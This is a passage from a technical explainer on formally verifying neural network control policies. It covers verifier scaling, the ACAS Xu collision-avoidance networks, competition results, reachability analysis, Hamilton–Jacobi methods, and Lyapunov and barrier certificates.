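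A GPU can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once, because the calculation is the same for each. This greatly reduces the running time but leaves the number of boxes unchanged. If a GPU makes the work 4,096 times faster, it allows six more rounds of halving every side in the same running time when the network has two inputs, but only one more when it has twelve.

### What makes one check harder than another

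The computation needed to verify a network depends more on the number of undecided neurons than on the total number. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split about 10 percent of the ReLUs, the bounds decided the rest. The benchmark tool ReluSplitter makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network so that more neurons are undecided, without changing what the network computes. Two policies that behave identically can therefore need very different amounts of computation to verify.

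A larger input region leaves more neurons undecided. Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft-avoidance network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs gives the same advice for all inputs within a distance δ of one chosen point.

| δ | Time to prove |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | 1,331 seconds |
| 0.075 | 4,344 seconds |
| 0.1 | 14,560 seconds (about 4 hours) |

Making the region ten times wider multiplied the verification time by about 2,400. The region's volume grew 100,000-fold, so the time grew much less than it would have for a search that takes time proportional to volume.

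The pattern holds for a fixed network but not necessarily between networks. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers that were each trained to resist changes of a particular size. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6 percent of images for a network trained and tested with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, but on 1.3 percent for a network of the same design trained and tested at 8/255.

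Input dimension affects the cost mainly when the verifier splits the inputs. This is impractical for an image with 3,072 pixel values, so verifiers instead consider separate cases for each undecided neuron being on or off. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to how it includes these cases in the linear bounds. For a controller with a few inputs and many neurons, splitting the inputs is often better.

The type of activation determines whether splitting can make the bounds exact. Once splitting has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, the network is linear and its bounds are exact. Functions such as tanh and sine are curved everywhere except at isolated points, so smaller boxes reduce the error without removing it. Equations of motion often contain sines and products of variables, which need their own bounding lines. For one competition benchmark on quadrotor stability, the α,β-CROWN team replaced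 the drone's equations with a small ReLU network, so that ReLU was the only nonlinearity.

A narrow margin also makes a proof longer. In the two-neuron example, the true maximum is 2. Proving a limit of 3.1 takes one bound, 2.5 takes five, and 2.1 takes eleven. A limit of exactly 2 still holds, but cutting the inputs never proves it, because the bound for the box next to x₁ = 1 stays slightly above 2 however thin that box becomes. Splitting the neurons proves it in the four cases of the first table.

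Computers normally round their results, and a rounding error could in principle make a false claim appear proven. Exact arithmetic avoids this, but Katz and colleagues estimate that it is usually at least ten times slower. They instead used rounded arithmetic with regular error checks, which they acknowledge does not guarantee soundness.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about storing it on certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 MB in total. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs. The outputs score the options "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

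Katz and colleagues built the verifier Reluplex to check these networks by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch. It considers the neuron's on and off cases separately only after five repairs. On eight simple test queries with a limit of four hours each, the commercial solver Gurobi finished three in about a second and timed out on the other five, all of which required splitting into these cases. Reluplex solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds.

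Realistic properties took much longer. One is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours, an average of 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. It made about 37,000 splits per network, compared with 2^300 possible cases. Across all ten properties, it settled 166 of 171 queries in about ten days of computation.

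The 2026 competition used the same networks and properties in 186 combinations, with a limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all of them on a machine with 32 virtual processor cores and an A10G GPU. PyRAT's times add up to about five minutes, plus 7.5 seconds per run to start the program. PyRAT was therefore thousands of times faster than Reluplex, though the newer machine accounts for part of the difference, and developers have had years to tune their tools on these networks.

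Running time still varied between instances and tools. PyRAT took less than two seconds on most instances. On one instance, PyRAT took 25.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 3.9, while on another both took about 13 seconds. For a network of this size, C_check in the overhead ratio can be much smaller than the 83 seconds of GPU time it takes to train a controller to swing up a pendulum.

These proofs concern the advice for a given situation. Whether two aircraft that follow it stay apart is a question about the closed loop.

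### What current verifiers can solve

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 94 percent of these instances, and Vibecheck came second with 92 percent. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

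The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of these benchmarks, on the same type of machine as above. Solving an instance means either proving the property or finding a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Network parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | About 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
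| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | About 27 seconds | 80 of 80 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 network is over a thousand times larger than the transformers, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers also contain activations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

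These percentages do not give the chance of success on a new problem, because the tools' developers vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and some benchmarks are deliberately easy or hard. The transformers are kept to two or three layers, which makes them easier to handle in some respects. The CIFAR-100 benchmark is harder because it excludes images that a single linear bound can verify.

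The results also depend on the tools being sound. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The competition could not easily check these claims because the benchmark's designers had removed the images with known counterexamples. On two other benchmarks, ACT gave ten incorrect answers. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though α,β-CROWN did so only once. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would take more computation.

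### Why image results do not transfer to control

Most of the large networks in the competition are image classifiers, and the usual property is *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to one particular image do not change its label. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, each allowed to change by up to 2/255 either way, the proof covers only a box that makes up about one part in 10^5,500 of the input space. A controller's specification may have to hold everywhere in a region thousands or millions of times larger than any box on which a single bound can prove it.

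The competition's organisers entered a baseline called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. On a set of image classifiers with 575,000 to 1.1 million parameters, it proved 21 properties, while the best tools proved 25. On the safety certificates for control, whose networks have at most about 4,000 parameters, it proved none of the six true properties, while α,β-CROWN proved all six. The control networks are far smaller, but their properties cover the whole state space, and proving them required branch and bound.

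Gaps in what can be proved are also acceptable in image classification but may not be in control. One CIFAR-10 network in Ladner and colleagues' report labels 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove local robustness for 66 percent, which is a useful score for a classifier. Trying to close such gaps can take a lot of computation. Across six image networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer, using about 35 days of computation in total.

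Even proving local robustness in every state would not show whether a policy controls the system successfully. The crude pendulum policy described earlier is locally robust in almost every state, because its torque changes only where the push switches direction, yet it topples the rod.

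## Following the closed loop through time

One standard property of the ACAS Xu networks is that they advise a turn when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that proving such properties does not prove the system safe. The outcome also depends on how the aircraft responds to the advice, and the network may give different advice a second later.

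Verifiers usually follow the network and the aircraft together by computing *reachable sets*. A reachable set contains all the states a closed loop can be in at a given time, from a given set of starting states. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so a verifier computes a simpler, larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set never includes an unsafe state, the specification holds. If it does include one, the system may really be able to reach that state, or the state may lie outside the exact set.

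### One step, then the next

For the pendulum, the starting set could be a box of angles and speeds. The verifier first bounds the torque over the whole box, using linear bounds or a similar method. It then applies the equations of motion to every state in the box and every torque within the bounds, and encloses the results in a new set. This set contains every state the pendulum can reach after 0.05 seconds. The verifier checks the new set against the specification, then uses it as the starting set for the next step.

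Verifying twenty steps takes only about twenty times the computation of verifying one, but the errors can grow much faster. Suppose a system has a single state x, the policy u = −x/2 and the next state x + u, so each step halves x. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that keeps only these two ranges must allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, a pair that never occurs. It therefore computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state, which is half again as wide as the starting range, although the true range is only −0.5 to 0.5.

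Splitting the starting set reduces this error. If the verifier cuts the starting range into N equal pieces and follows each one separately, a piece with centre c has, after k steps,

$$\text{centre}=\frac{c}{2^{k}},\qquad \text{half-width}=\frac{1.5^{k}}{N}.$$

The centres move correctly, and the error is proportional to the size of the pieces.

| Steps | True range | 1 piece | 10 pieces | 100 pieces |
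|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | ±0.6 | ±0.51 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±7.6 | ±0.79 | ±0.11 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 | ±5.8 | ±0.58 |

Splitting delays the growth but does not stop it. The verifier needs 58 pieces to show that x is still between −1 and 1 after 10 steps, and 3,326 to show it after 20. If a system had four state variables and each needed 58 pieces, the verifier would have to follow more than 11 million boxes.

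In this example, substituting the policy into the equation removes the error, because it gives x + u = x/2 exactly. α,β-CROWN can do something similar for real systems by bounding the network and the equations of motion as one function, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains. However, sines, products and undecided ReLUs still leave a gap between the bounds and the true function, and each time step adds another.

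The shape used to enclose the set can also cause errors. Suppose the motion turns a square of states by 45 degrees at each step, and the verifier encloses each result in an upright square. Each new square is 1.41 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed one is 16 times as wide. Verifiers reduce this error by using more flexible shapes, which take more computation per step.

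### What current tools can follow

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of an annual friendly competition for tools that verify neural network controllers in a closed loop. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server, with a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 processor. The networks have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table covers three of the tools, and its times are for complete proofs unless marked otherwise. The report gives no time limit.

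| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20 steps) | 4.1 s | 0.65 s | 4.1 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 s (20 steps) | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s (20 steps) | Undecided after 5.6 s | 67 s | 825 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s (50 steps) | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40 steps) | Undecided after 95 s | No result listed | Undecided after 7.5 s |
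| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 3 s (30 steps) | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50 steps) | 33 s | 3,466 s | Undecided after 9.5 s |

The number of state variables does not predict verification time well. CORA verified the quadrotor, which has 12 variables and a network of three 64-neuron layers, but could not decide whether the double pendulum, which has four variables, met its specification. The quadrotor also always starts level and without rotating, so its starting set has zero width in six of its 12 dimensions.

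How a tool represents sets can matter more. CORA uses polynomials to describe sets with curved boundaries, and it took about half a minute on the quadrotor. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers made each of the six starting ranges 100 times narrower, leaving a trillionth of the original volume.

Long horizons also make verification hard. In the cart-pole benchmark, a cart has to balance a pole, and the policy acts 500 times in 10 seconds. Only CORA produced a proof. The proof took 227 seconds and covered a starting set with each range cut to 40 percent of its original width, which leaves about 2.6 percent of the original volume.

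Most of the benchmark policies learned to imitate another controller. The docking policy came from reinforcement learning, and no tool has verified it. It looks stable in simulation, but the reachable set CORA computed grew too large to prove that the policy meets its specification. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification itself, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other spacecraft. Training can make verification easier. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a navigation policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained to tolerate uncertain states.

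The four tools have become faster, but the list of benchmarks they solve has hardly changed. JuliaReach needed 40 minutes for the double pendulum in 2025 and 14 minutes in 2026, after its developers rewrote part of the code.

Even the fast proofs cover only a small set of starting states for a short time. The pendulum's starting set is a box 0.175 radians wide and 0.2 radians per second high. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* uses a region over 16,000 times as large for its pendulum. Covering that region at 0.65 seconds per box would take about three hours, and the result would hold for only one second of motion.

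The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the policy updates its action continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under that assumption, the pendulum policy fails its specification because, from one corner of the box, the rod has not reached the safe range after half a second. The other three tools proved the same network correct with updates every 0.05 seconds. A proof about a closed loop therefore depends on how often the policy updates its action as well as on its weights.

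### All the steps in one query

A verifier can avoid the accumulating error by handling all the steps at once. To check k steps, it makes k copies of the network and adds constraints that link each copy's input to the previous copy's output. A tool for single networks can then check the copies as one large network. This is a form of *bounded model checking*, a standard technique for finding errors in hardware and software.

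The drawback is that the number of on-off combinations can rise from 2^n for one copy of a network with n ReLUs to 2^(kn) for k copies. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) built a tool called whiRL that works this way and applied it to three policies for computer systems, with 20, 48 and 384 neurons. For the 48-neuron policy, the worst case rises from about 10^14 combinations for one step to about 10^115 for eight.

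That policy, Aurora, sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet. One requirement is that it eventually slows down if packets keep getting lost. whiRL searched for a loop of states in which the policy never slows down, since a loop can repeat forever. It found no such loop of eight steps or fewer.

| Steps (k) | Time on one processor thread |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Seconds |
| 4 to 6 | Minutes |
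| 7 and 8 | Hours |
| 9 and 10 | No answer after 24 hours |

Failures were often much quicker to find. Aurora should eventually speed up when the connection is excellent, but within seconds whiRL found a two-step loop in which Aurora keeps lowering its sending rate to the minimum and stays there. The second policy, Pensieve, picks the resolution of streamed video. In the counterexamples, it downloads every new piece of a short video at the lowest resolution even though the connection could handle a higher one. whiRL also showed that Pensieve does not keep choosing high resolutions on a very poor connection, for videos of up to eight further pieces. These checks took from a few seconds to about an hour.

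DeepRM, the third policy, assigns computing jobs to a cluster. It failed three of its four requirements in a single step, including two that prohibit starting a job when the processors and memory are fully in use. Each check took several seconds.

Eliyahu and colleagues had to change all three policies before whiRL could handle them. They replaced Aurora's tanh activations with ReLUs and retrained it, and they made the other two output a single action instead of probabilities. Some of the original systems also have hand-written rules that override the network. The failures are therefore failures of the modified policies and may not occur in the systems people use.

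### Policies that choose at random

A policy that picks its actions at random needs a different kind of proof, because even a good policy may have a small chance of failing. Bacci and Parker computed upper bounds on that chance in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used PPO to train policies with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. Their verifier groups similar states and bounds the probability of each action within each group.

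The groups form a Markov decision process (MDP), a model made of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. Here each probability is given as a range instead of a single number. A standard algorithm finds the highest probability of failure that these ranges allow. Most of the computing time went into building the groups, which requires solving many optimisation problems about the network.

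The verifier could usually follow only a few steps within the three-hour timeout on a four-core 4.2 GHz computer. It took 69 minutes to show that a pendulum starting within 0.05 radians of the vertical has at most a 5.7 percent chance of failure within six steps. That is roughly 50 times the 83 seconds PPO needs to learn to swing a pendulum up, although the machines and tasks differ.

More computation gives tighter bounds. For a car following another, one setting took 29 minutes to compute an upper bound of 62 percent on the chance of a collision within seven steps. Another setting took 152 minutes and gave a bound of 3.1 percent for the same policy, so most of the 62 percent was due to error in the method.

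### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran used a third approach for ACAS Xu. They made the system round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. The advice is then constant within each grid cell, so the verifier can find it by running the network once. This works for any size or type of network, but the number of cells is manageable only because the networks have few inputs.

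The verifier starts from the collision states, where two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, and divides them into blocks. For each block and each possible advisory, it calculates exactly which states lead there one second later. It then runs the networks on the rounded states and keeps only those for which the networks give that advisory. It repeats these steps, moving further back in time. If no earlier states are left, the block is proved safe. If it reaches states where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range, it has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

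The assumptions favour the system: the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the controlled aircraft follows each advisory at once. A coarse grid had 1,267,200 blocks to check. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these cases with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

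In one case, a fast aircraft approaches a slow one from behind. The slow aircraft is already moving out of the way when the network's output turns it back into the other's path. VNN-COMP's best tools settle all the standard questions about these networks within minutes, but those questions do not cover this failure. The networks are an early prototype, so the result does not show that later versions of ACAS Xu have the same fault.

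Bak and Tran then restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, the verifier proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. The proof does not extend to the original networks, though an aircraft could fly the rounded system instead. Just below this range, at 964 feet per second, the original networks allowed a collision.

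Random testing would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft were also closing vertically. About one in 20 million ended in a collision, and own speed never exceeded 343 feet per second in those collisions.

An earlier study of a simpler version of the system, with both speeds fixed, had used 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran's method handled the larger networks at the same two speeds in 60.6 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, which is at most 2.2 processor-hours. The computation therefore fell by a factor of about 100, far less than the reduction in elapsed time.

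### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The methods so far check a given policy. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* finds the states from which some policy could stay safe, even against the worst possible wind or opponent. For every state x and time t, it computes a value V(x, t), the smallest signed distance to the unsafe set between t and the end of the horizon T if the policy acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as harmful as possible. If V is zero or less, a violation is unavoidable in the worst case.

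At the end of the horizon, V is simply the current distance to the unsafe set, ℓ(x). The program then works backwards in short time steps Δ:

$$V(x,t)\approx\min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,V\big(x+f(x,u,d)\,\Delta,\;t+\Delta\big)\Big\}.$$

Here f is the rate at which the state changes under action u and disturbance d. The first term is the distance now, and the second is the smallest distance later. As Δ shrinks, this rule becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi partial differential equation. Its solution also provides a safe policy, in which the controller takes the action that keeps V highest when the state is near the boundary of the unavoidable region. To check an existing policy instead, one can replace the maximum over u with that policy's action.

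The standard method stores V on a grid and updates every cell at each time step. The table assumes 100 cells per dimension, a billion cell updates per second and four bytes per cell.

| State variables | Cells | Time for one sweep | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (pendulum) | 10^4 | 10 microseconds | 40 kB |
| 4 | 10^8 | 0.1 seconds | 400 MB |
| 5 | 10^10 | 10 seconds | 40 GB |
| 6 | 10^12 | 17 minutes | 4 TB |
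| 12 (quadrotor) | 10^24 | 32 million years | 4 trillion TB |

A full solution needs many sweeps. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) reports that, in practice, the method works directly for up to about five state variables. Researchers have tried seven with a very coarse grid, but numerical errors built up quickly.

Within that limit, grid methods have become very fast. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solved a pursuit problem with four variables and about a million cells in 16 milliseconds on one RTX 4000 Ada GPU. At that speed, a robot could recompute its safe region many times a second as conditions change. Earlier systems typically spent minutes or hours computing it once in advance. The grid had only 31 cells per dimension, but even at that resolution a quadrotor would need about 8 × 10^17 cells, and each sweep would take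 25 years at the assumed rate.

A grid solution is also an approximation. It approaches the true answer as the cells shrink, but on any grid the boundary of the safe region may be slightly wrong.

### Avoiding the grid

Breaking the system into parts can reduce the computation. Three aircraft, each with two position coordinates and a heading, have nine state variables in total. A grid with 100 divisions per variable would then have 10^18 cells. Each pair of aircraft needs only three variables, for their relative position and heading, so separate grids for the three pairs have 3 million cells in total.

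The drawback is that pairwise calculations miss interactions among all three aircraft. For example, one aircraft may be able to escape a pursuer only by flying into the third. Bansal and Tomlin found states from which the pursuer can force the other two aircraft to collide, even though every pairwise calculation marks those states as safe.

DeepReach, Bansal and Tomlin's method, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs V. Training samples random states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the Hamilton–Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The network has three layers of 512 units. It uses sine activations because the equation involves the slopes of V, which ReLU networks represented poorly.

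On a single GPU, training took about 16 hours for a problem with three state variables, 17 hours for six, 20 for nine and 25 for ten. Training time hardly depends on dimension in these examples, but it is very long even for three variables. Weekly and Bayen's grid solved a version of the three-variable problem in 9 milliseconds, though on much newer hardware. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect the method to scale well for every system, but they suggest that many robots may have value functions that are structurally simpler than their number of variables implies.

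The learned value comes without a guarantee. In the three-variable problem, the network put 0.43 percent of the volume on the wrong side of the boundary. The nine-variable problem has no grid solution for comparison, so its result needs a different kind of check.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use simulation to check the region that a neural network marks as safe. They draw random states from the region, run the learned policy from each, and count the failures. From this count they calculate, with very high confidence, an upper limit on the unsafe share of the region. For three vehicles with nine state variables in total, they could guarantee that 99.999 percent of a region with a volume of 0.56 was safe. Lowering the guarantee to 99.974 percent enlarged the region to 0.81. The remaining unsafe states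 could be anywhere in the region, including places the vehicles often pass through.

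## Certificates: costly to find, cheaper to check

Computing reachable sets takes more work for every extra step, and the errors build up. A certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, avoids both problems because the verifier has to check only one step from each state, but someone has to find the certificate first.

### A Lyapunov function checked by hand

Suppose the closed loop moves from state x to state g(x) in one step, and x* is the target. A function V is a Lyapunov function on a region S if

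$$V(x^*)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\ \text{ for } x\neq x^*,\qquad V(g(x))\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

for every x in S, where κ is a positive constant. As long as the state stays in S, V shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step. After k steps it is at most (1 − κ)^k times its starting value. V is zero only at the target, so the state has to approach the target.

In the earlier example where each step halves x, a verifier that tracked ranges needed 3,326 pieces to show that x is still between −1 and 1 after 20 steps. With V(x) = x², the next value of V is x²/4, a quarter of the current one. This one-line calculation proves that x shrinks towards zero from every starting point, for any number of steps.

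A nonlinear term makes the example more typical. Let the next state be x + x³/2 + u, with the same policy u = −x/2. Then

$$g(x)=\frac{x\,(1+x^2)}{2},\qquad V(g(x))=\Big(\frac{1+x^2}{2}\Big)^{2}x^2.$$

The factor in front of x² is below 1 exactly when x is between −1 and 1. For x between −0.9 and 0.9, it is at most 0.82, so the third condition holds there with κ = 0.18. Because V falls, the state stays in that range, so the range is part of the region of attraction. A state that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.81 and then approaches zero, while one that starts at 1.1 moves to 1.22 and keeps growing.

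Choosing the region takes some care. α,β-CROWN checks conditions over boxes, and on the box from −1.5 to 1.5 the third condition fails at x = 1.2, although the certificate is valid closer to zero. Older methods required V to fall everywhere in the box. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* requires only that, for every x in the box, either V(x) is at least some threshold ρ, or V falls by enough and the next state is still in the box. With ρ = 0.81, the example passes. This change mattered for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, which has six state variables. Under the older condition, a search during training could always find counterexamples, so there was no valid certificate to verify.

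In continuous time, the third condition says that V must fall at every instant:

$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)<0,$$

where f is the rate at which the state changes. The verifier now has to bound the gradient of one network multiplied by equations that contain another. Products are hard to enclose between straight lines, which makes the continuous version considerably harder to prove.

### Safety, and systems with chance

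A *barrier function* h proves safety without proving that the system arrives anywhere. It is positive at safe states and zero on the boundary of the safe set. The condition in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* is that

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha\,h\quad\text{wherever }h\ge 0,$$

for some positive α. Then h can fall no faster than exponential decay, and exponential decay never reaches zero. A system that starts with h above zero keeps it there.

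For the pendulum that must not lean more than 0.5 radians, a valid barrier function has to exclude not only states beyond the limit but also states within it where the rod is moving too fast to stop. The obvious candidate, h = 0.25 − θ², doesn't exclude the second kind. It fails as a barrier function because when the rod is at 0.5 radians and moving outwards, h is falling whatever the motor does, since torque can change the angle only by first changing the speed. The specification gives no formula for the boundary between states where the rod can still stop in time and states where it can't, and finding that boundary is most of the work.

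When random disturbances act on the system, V may rise now and then even under a good policy. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for this case, the *reach-avoid supermartingale*. It proves that the system reaches a target set without first entering an unsafe set, with probability at least p. The conditions are:

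- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least a fixed amount ε per step.

For p = 0.99, V starts at 1 or less and must be at least 100 at any unsafe state. A gambler who starts with one coin and never gets favourable odds has at most a 1 percent chance of ever holding 100. By the same theorem, V has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100. The fixed fall ε rules out the remaining possibility, that V stays below 100 forever without the system reaching its target.

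A small example shows how little has to be checked. The state is a positive number x, and each step multiplies it by 1.3 or 0.5 with equal probability. It starts at 1, the target is any value up to 0.1, and values of 100 or more are unsafe. The certificate V(x) = x has an expected next value of 0.9x, so outside the target it falls by more than 0.01 per step on average. The system therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 99 percent. Checking every possible random sequence instead would mean going through more than a million for the first 20 steps alone.

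The certificate has no time horizon, so it avoids a problem that Žikelić and colleagues point out in methods that build a finite MDP. Those methods add error at every step, so the model has to grow with the number of steps. Bacci and Parker's verifier works this way and could usually handle only a few steps. When there is an unsafe set, the supermartingale cannot prove a probability of 1, because 1/(1 − p) is undefined at p = 1. A certificate that falls short of the desired p may still be useful, because any valid certificate gives a lower bound on the probability. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses this fact and searches for the certificate with the highest bound.

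Checking the last condition means bounding an average over all disturbances. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) does this by dividing the state space into cells and using a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how fast a function can change. If every point in a cell is within distance r of the centre, and V's average fall at the centre exceeds the required margin by more than Lr, then V falls by at least the required margin on average throughout the cell. If the function can change ten times as fast, the cells must be a tenth as wide, so there are 100 times as many with two state variables and 10,000 times as many with four.

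### The counterexample-guided loop

People can write certificates by hand for only a few systems, so most recent methods train a neural network as the certificate, usually together with the policy. The standard procedure is *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, which *VeRecycle* (2025) describes as the state of the art for stochastic reach-avoid certificates too.

| Step | What the computer does | Part of ordinary training? |
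|---|---|---|
| Start | Trains or calculates a rough policy | Yes |
| Fit | Adjusts the policy and certificate until the inequalities hold at a sample of states | Partly |
| Attack | Searches for states where an inequality fails | No |
| Refit | Adds those states to the sample and fits again | Partly |
| Prove | Runs a sound verifier over the whole region | No |

The fitting steps use gradient descent, as in any neural network training. For a Lyapunov function, they reduce the amount by which V(g(x)) exceeds (1 − κ)V(x), averaged over the sample. An error in a single state invalidates a certificate, whereas PPO's critic can be wrong in a few states and still be useful. Fitting also differentiates through the system's equations, which model-free training never needs to do.

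Early systems ran a sound solver in every round to find counterexamples. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* replaced it with a gradient search on a GPU, like the one α,β-CROWN runs before it attempts a proof. The search may miss some counterexamples, but this does no harm during training because the sound verifier still runs at the end. That final check may take several runs because the method uses bisection to find the largest threshold ρ it can prove, halving the interval of possible values with each run. Narrowing the interval to 1 percent of its original width takes seven runs.

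Nobody can predict how many rounds the loop will need. Correcting the certificate at one state changes the network's weights, which also changes V and the policy at other states, where an inequality that used to hold may now fail. The number of violations therefore doesn't necessarily fall from one round to the next. The network may also be too small to represent any valid certificate, in which case the loop never ends. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) ran the loop five times on the same spacecraft task, and it took between 3 and 10 rounds.

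### Sums of squares and dReal

Before neural certificates, the main automatic method was *sum-of-squares programming*. It applies when the equations, the policy and V are all polynomials. Take a system where x changes at the rate −x − x³, again with V = x². Then

$$-\frac{dV}{dt}=2x^2+2x^4=\big(\sqrt2\,x\big)^2+\big(\sqrt2\,x^2\big)^2.$$

When the decrease in V is written as a sum of squares, it can't be negative, so V never rises. In the simplest cases, an optimisation program finds V and the squares at the same time. The result is already a proof, so there is no separate check to run and no need to repeat the search.

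The sum-of-squares method does not apply directly to a neural network with ReLU or tanh activations, and it scales badly with the number of state variables. Writing a polynomial of degree six as a sum of squares requires finding a square matrix with one row for each product of variables up to degree three. The matrix has 10 rows for two state variables, 84 for six and 455 for twelve.

The general-purpose solver dReal accepts almost any equation, including those containing neural networks, and it became the usual checker for continuous-time neural certificates. But it treats a network like any other long formula and doesn't use the layered structure that lets α,β-CROWN compute a bound in one backward sweep. It also doesn't check thousands of boxes at once on a GPU.

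### Finding and checking, timed separately

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, report both halves of the cost for the same systems. Their method trains a particular kind of Lyapunov function, based on a theorem of the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov:

$$W(x)=\tanh\Big(a\int_0^{\infty}\lVert\phi(t,x)\rVert^{p}\,dt\Big).$$

Here φ(t, x) is the state at time t after starting from x, with the target at zero, and a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up the system's distance from the target over the whole motion. It is finite if the system settles quickly enough and infinite if it never settles, and tanh maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The states where W is below 1 are exactly the region of attraction, whereas an ordinary Lyapunov function may cover only part of it.

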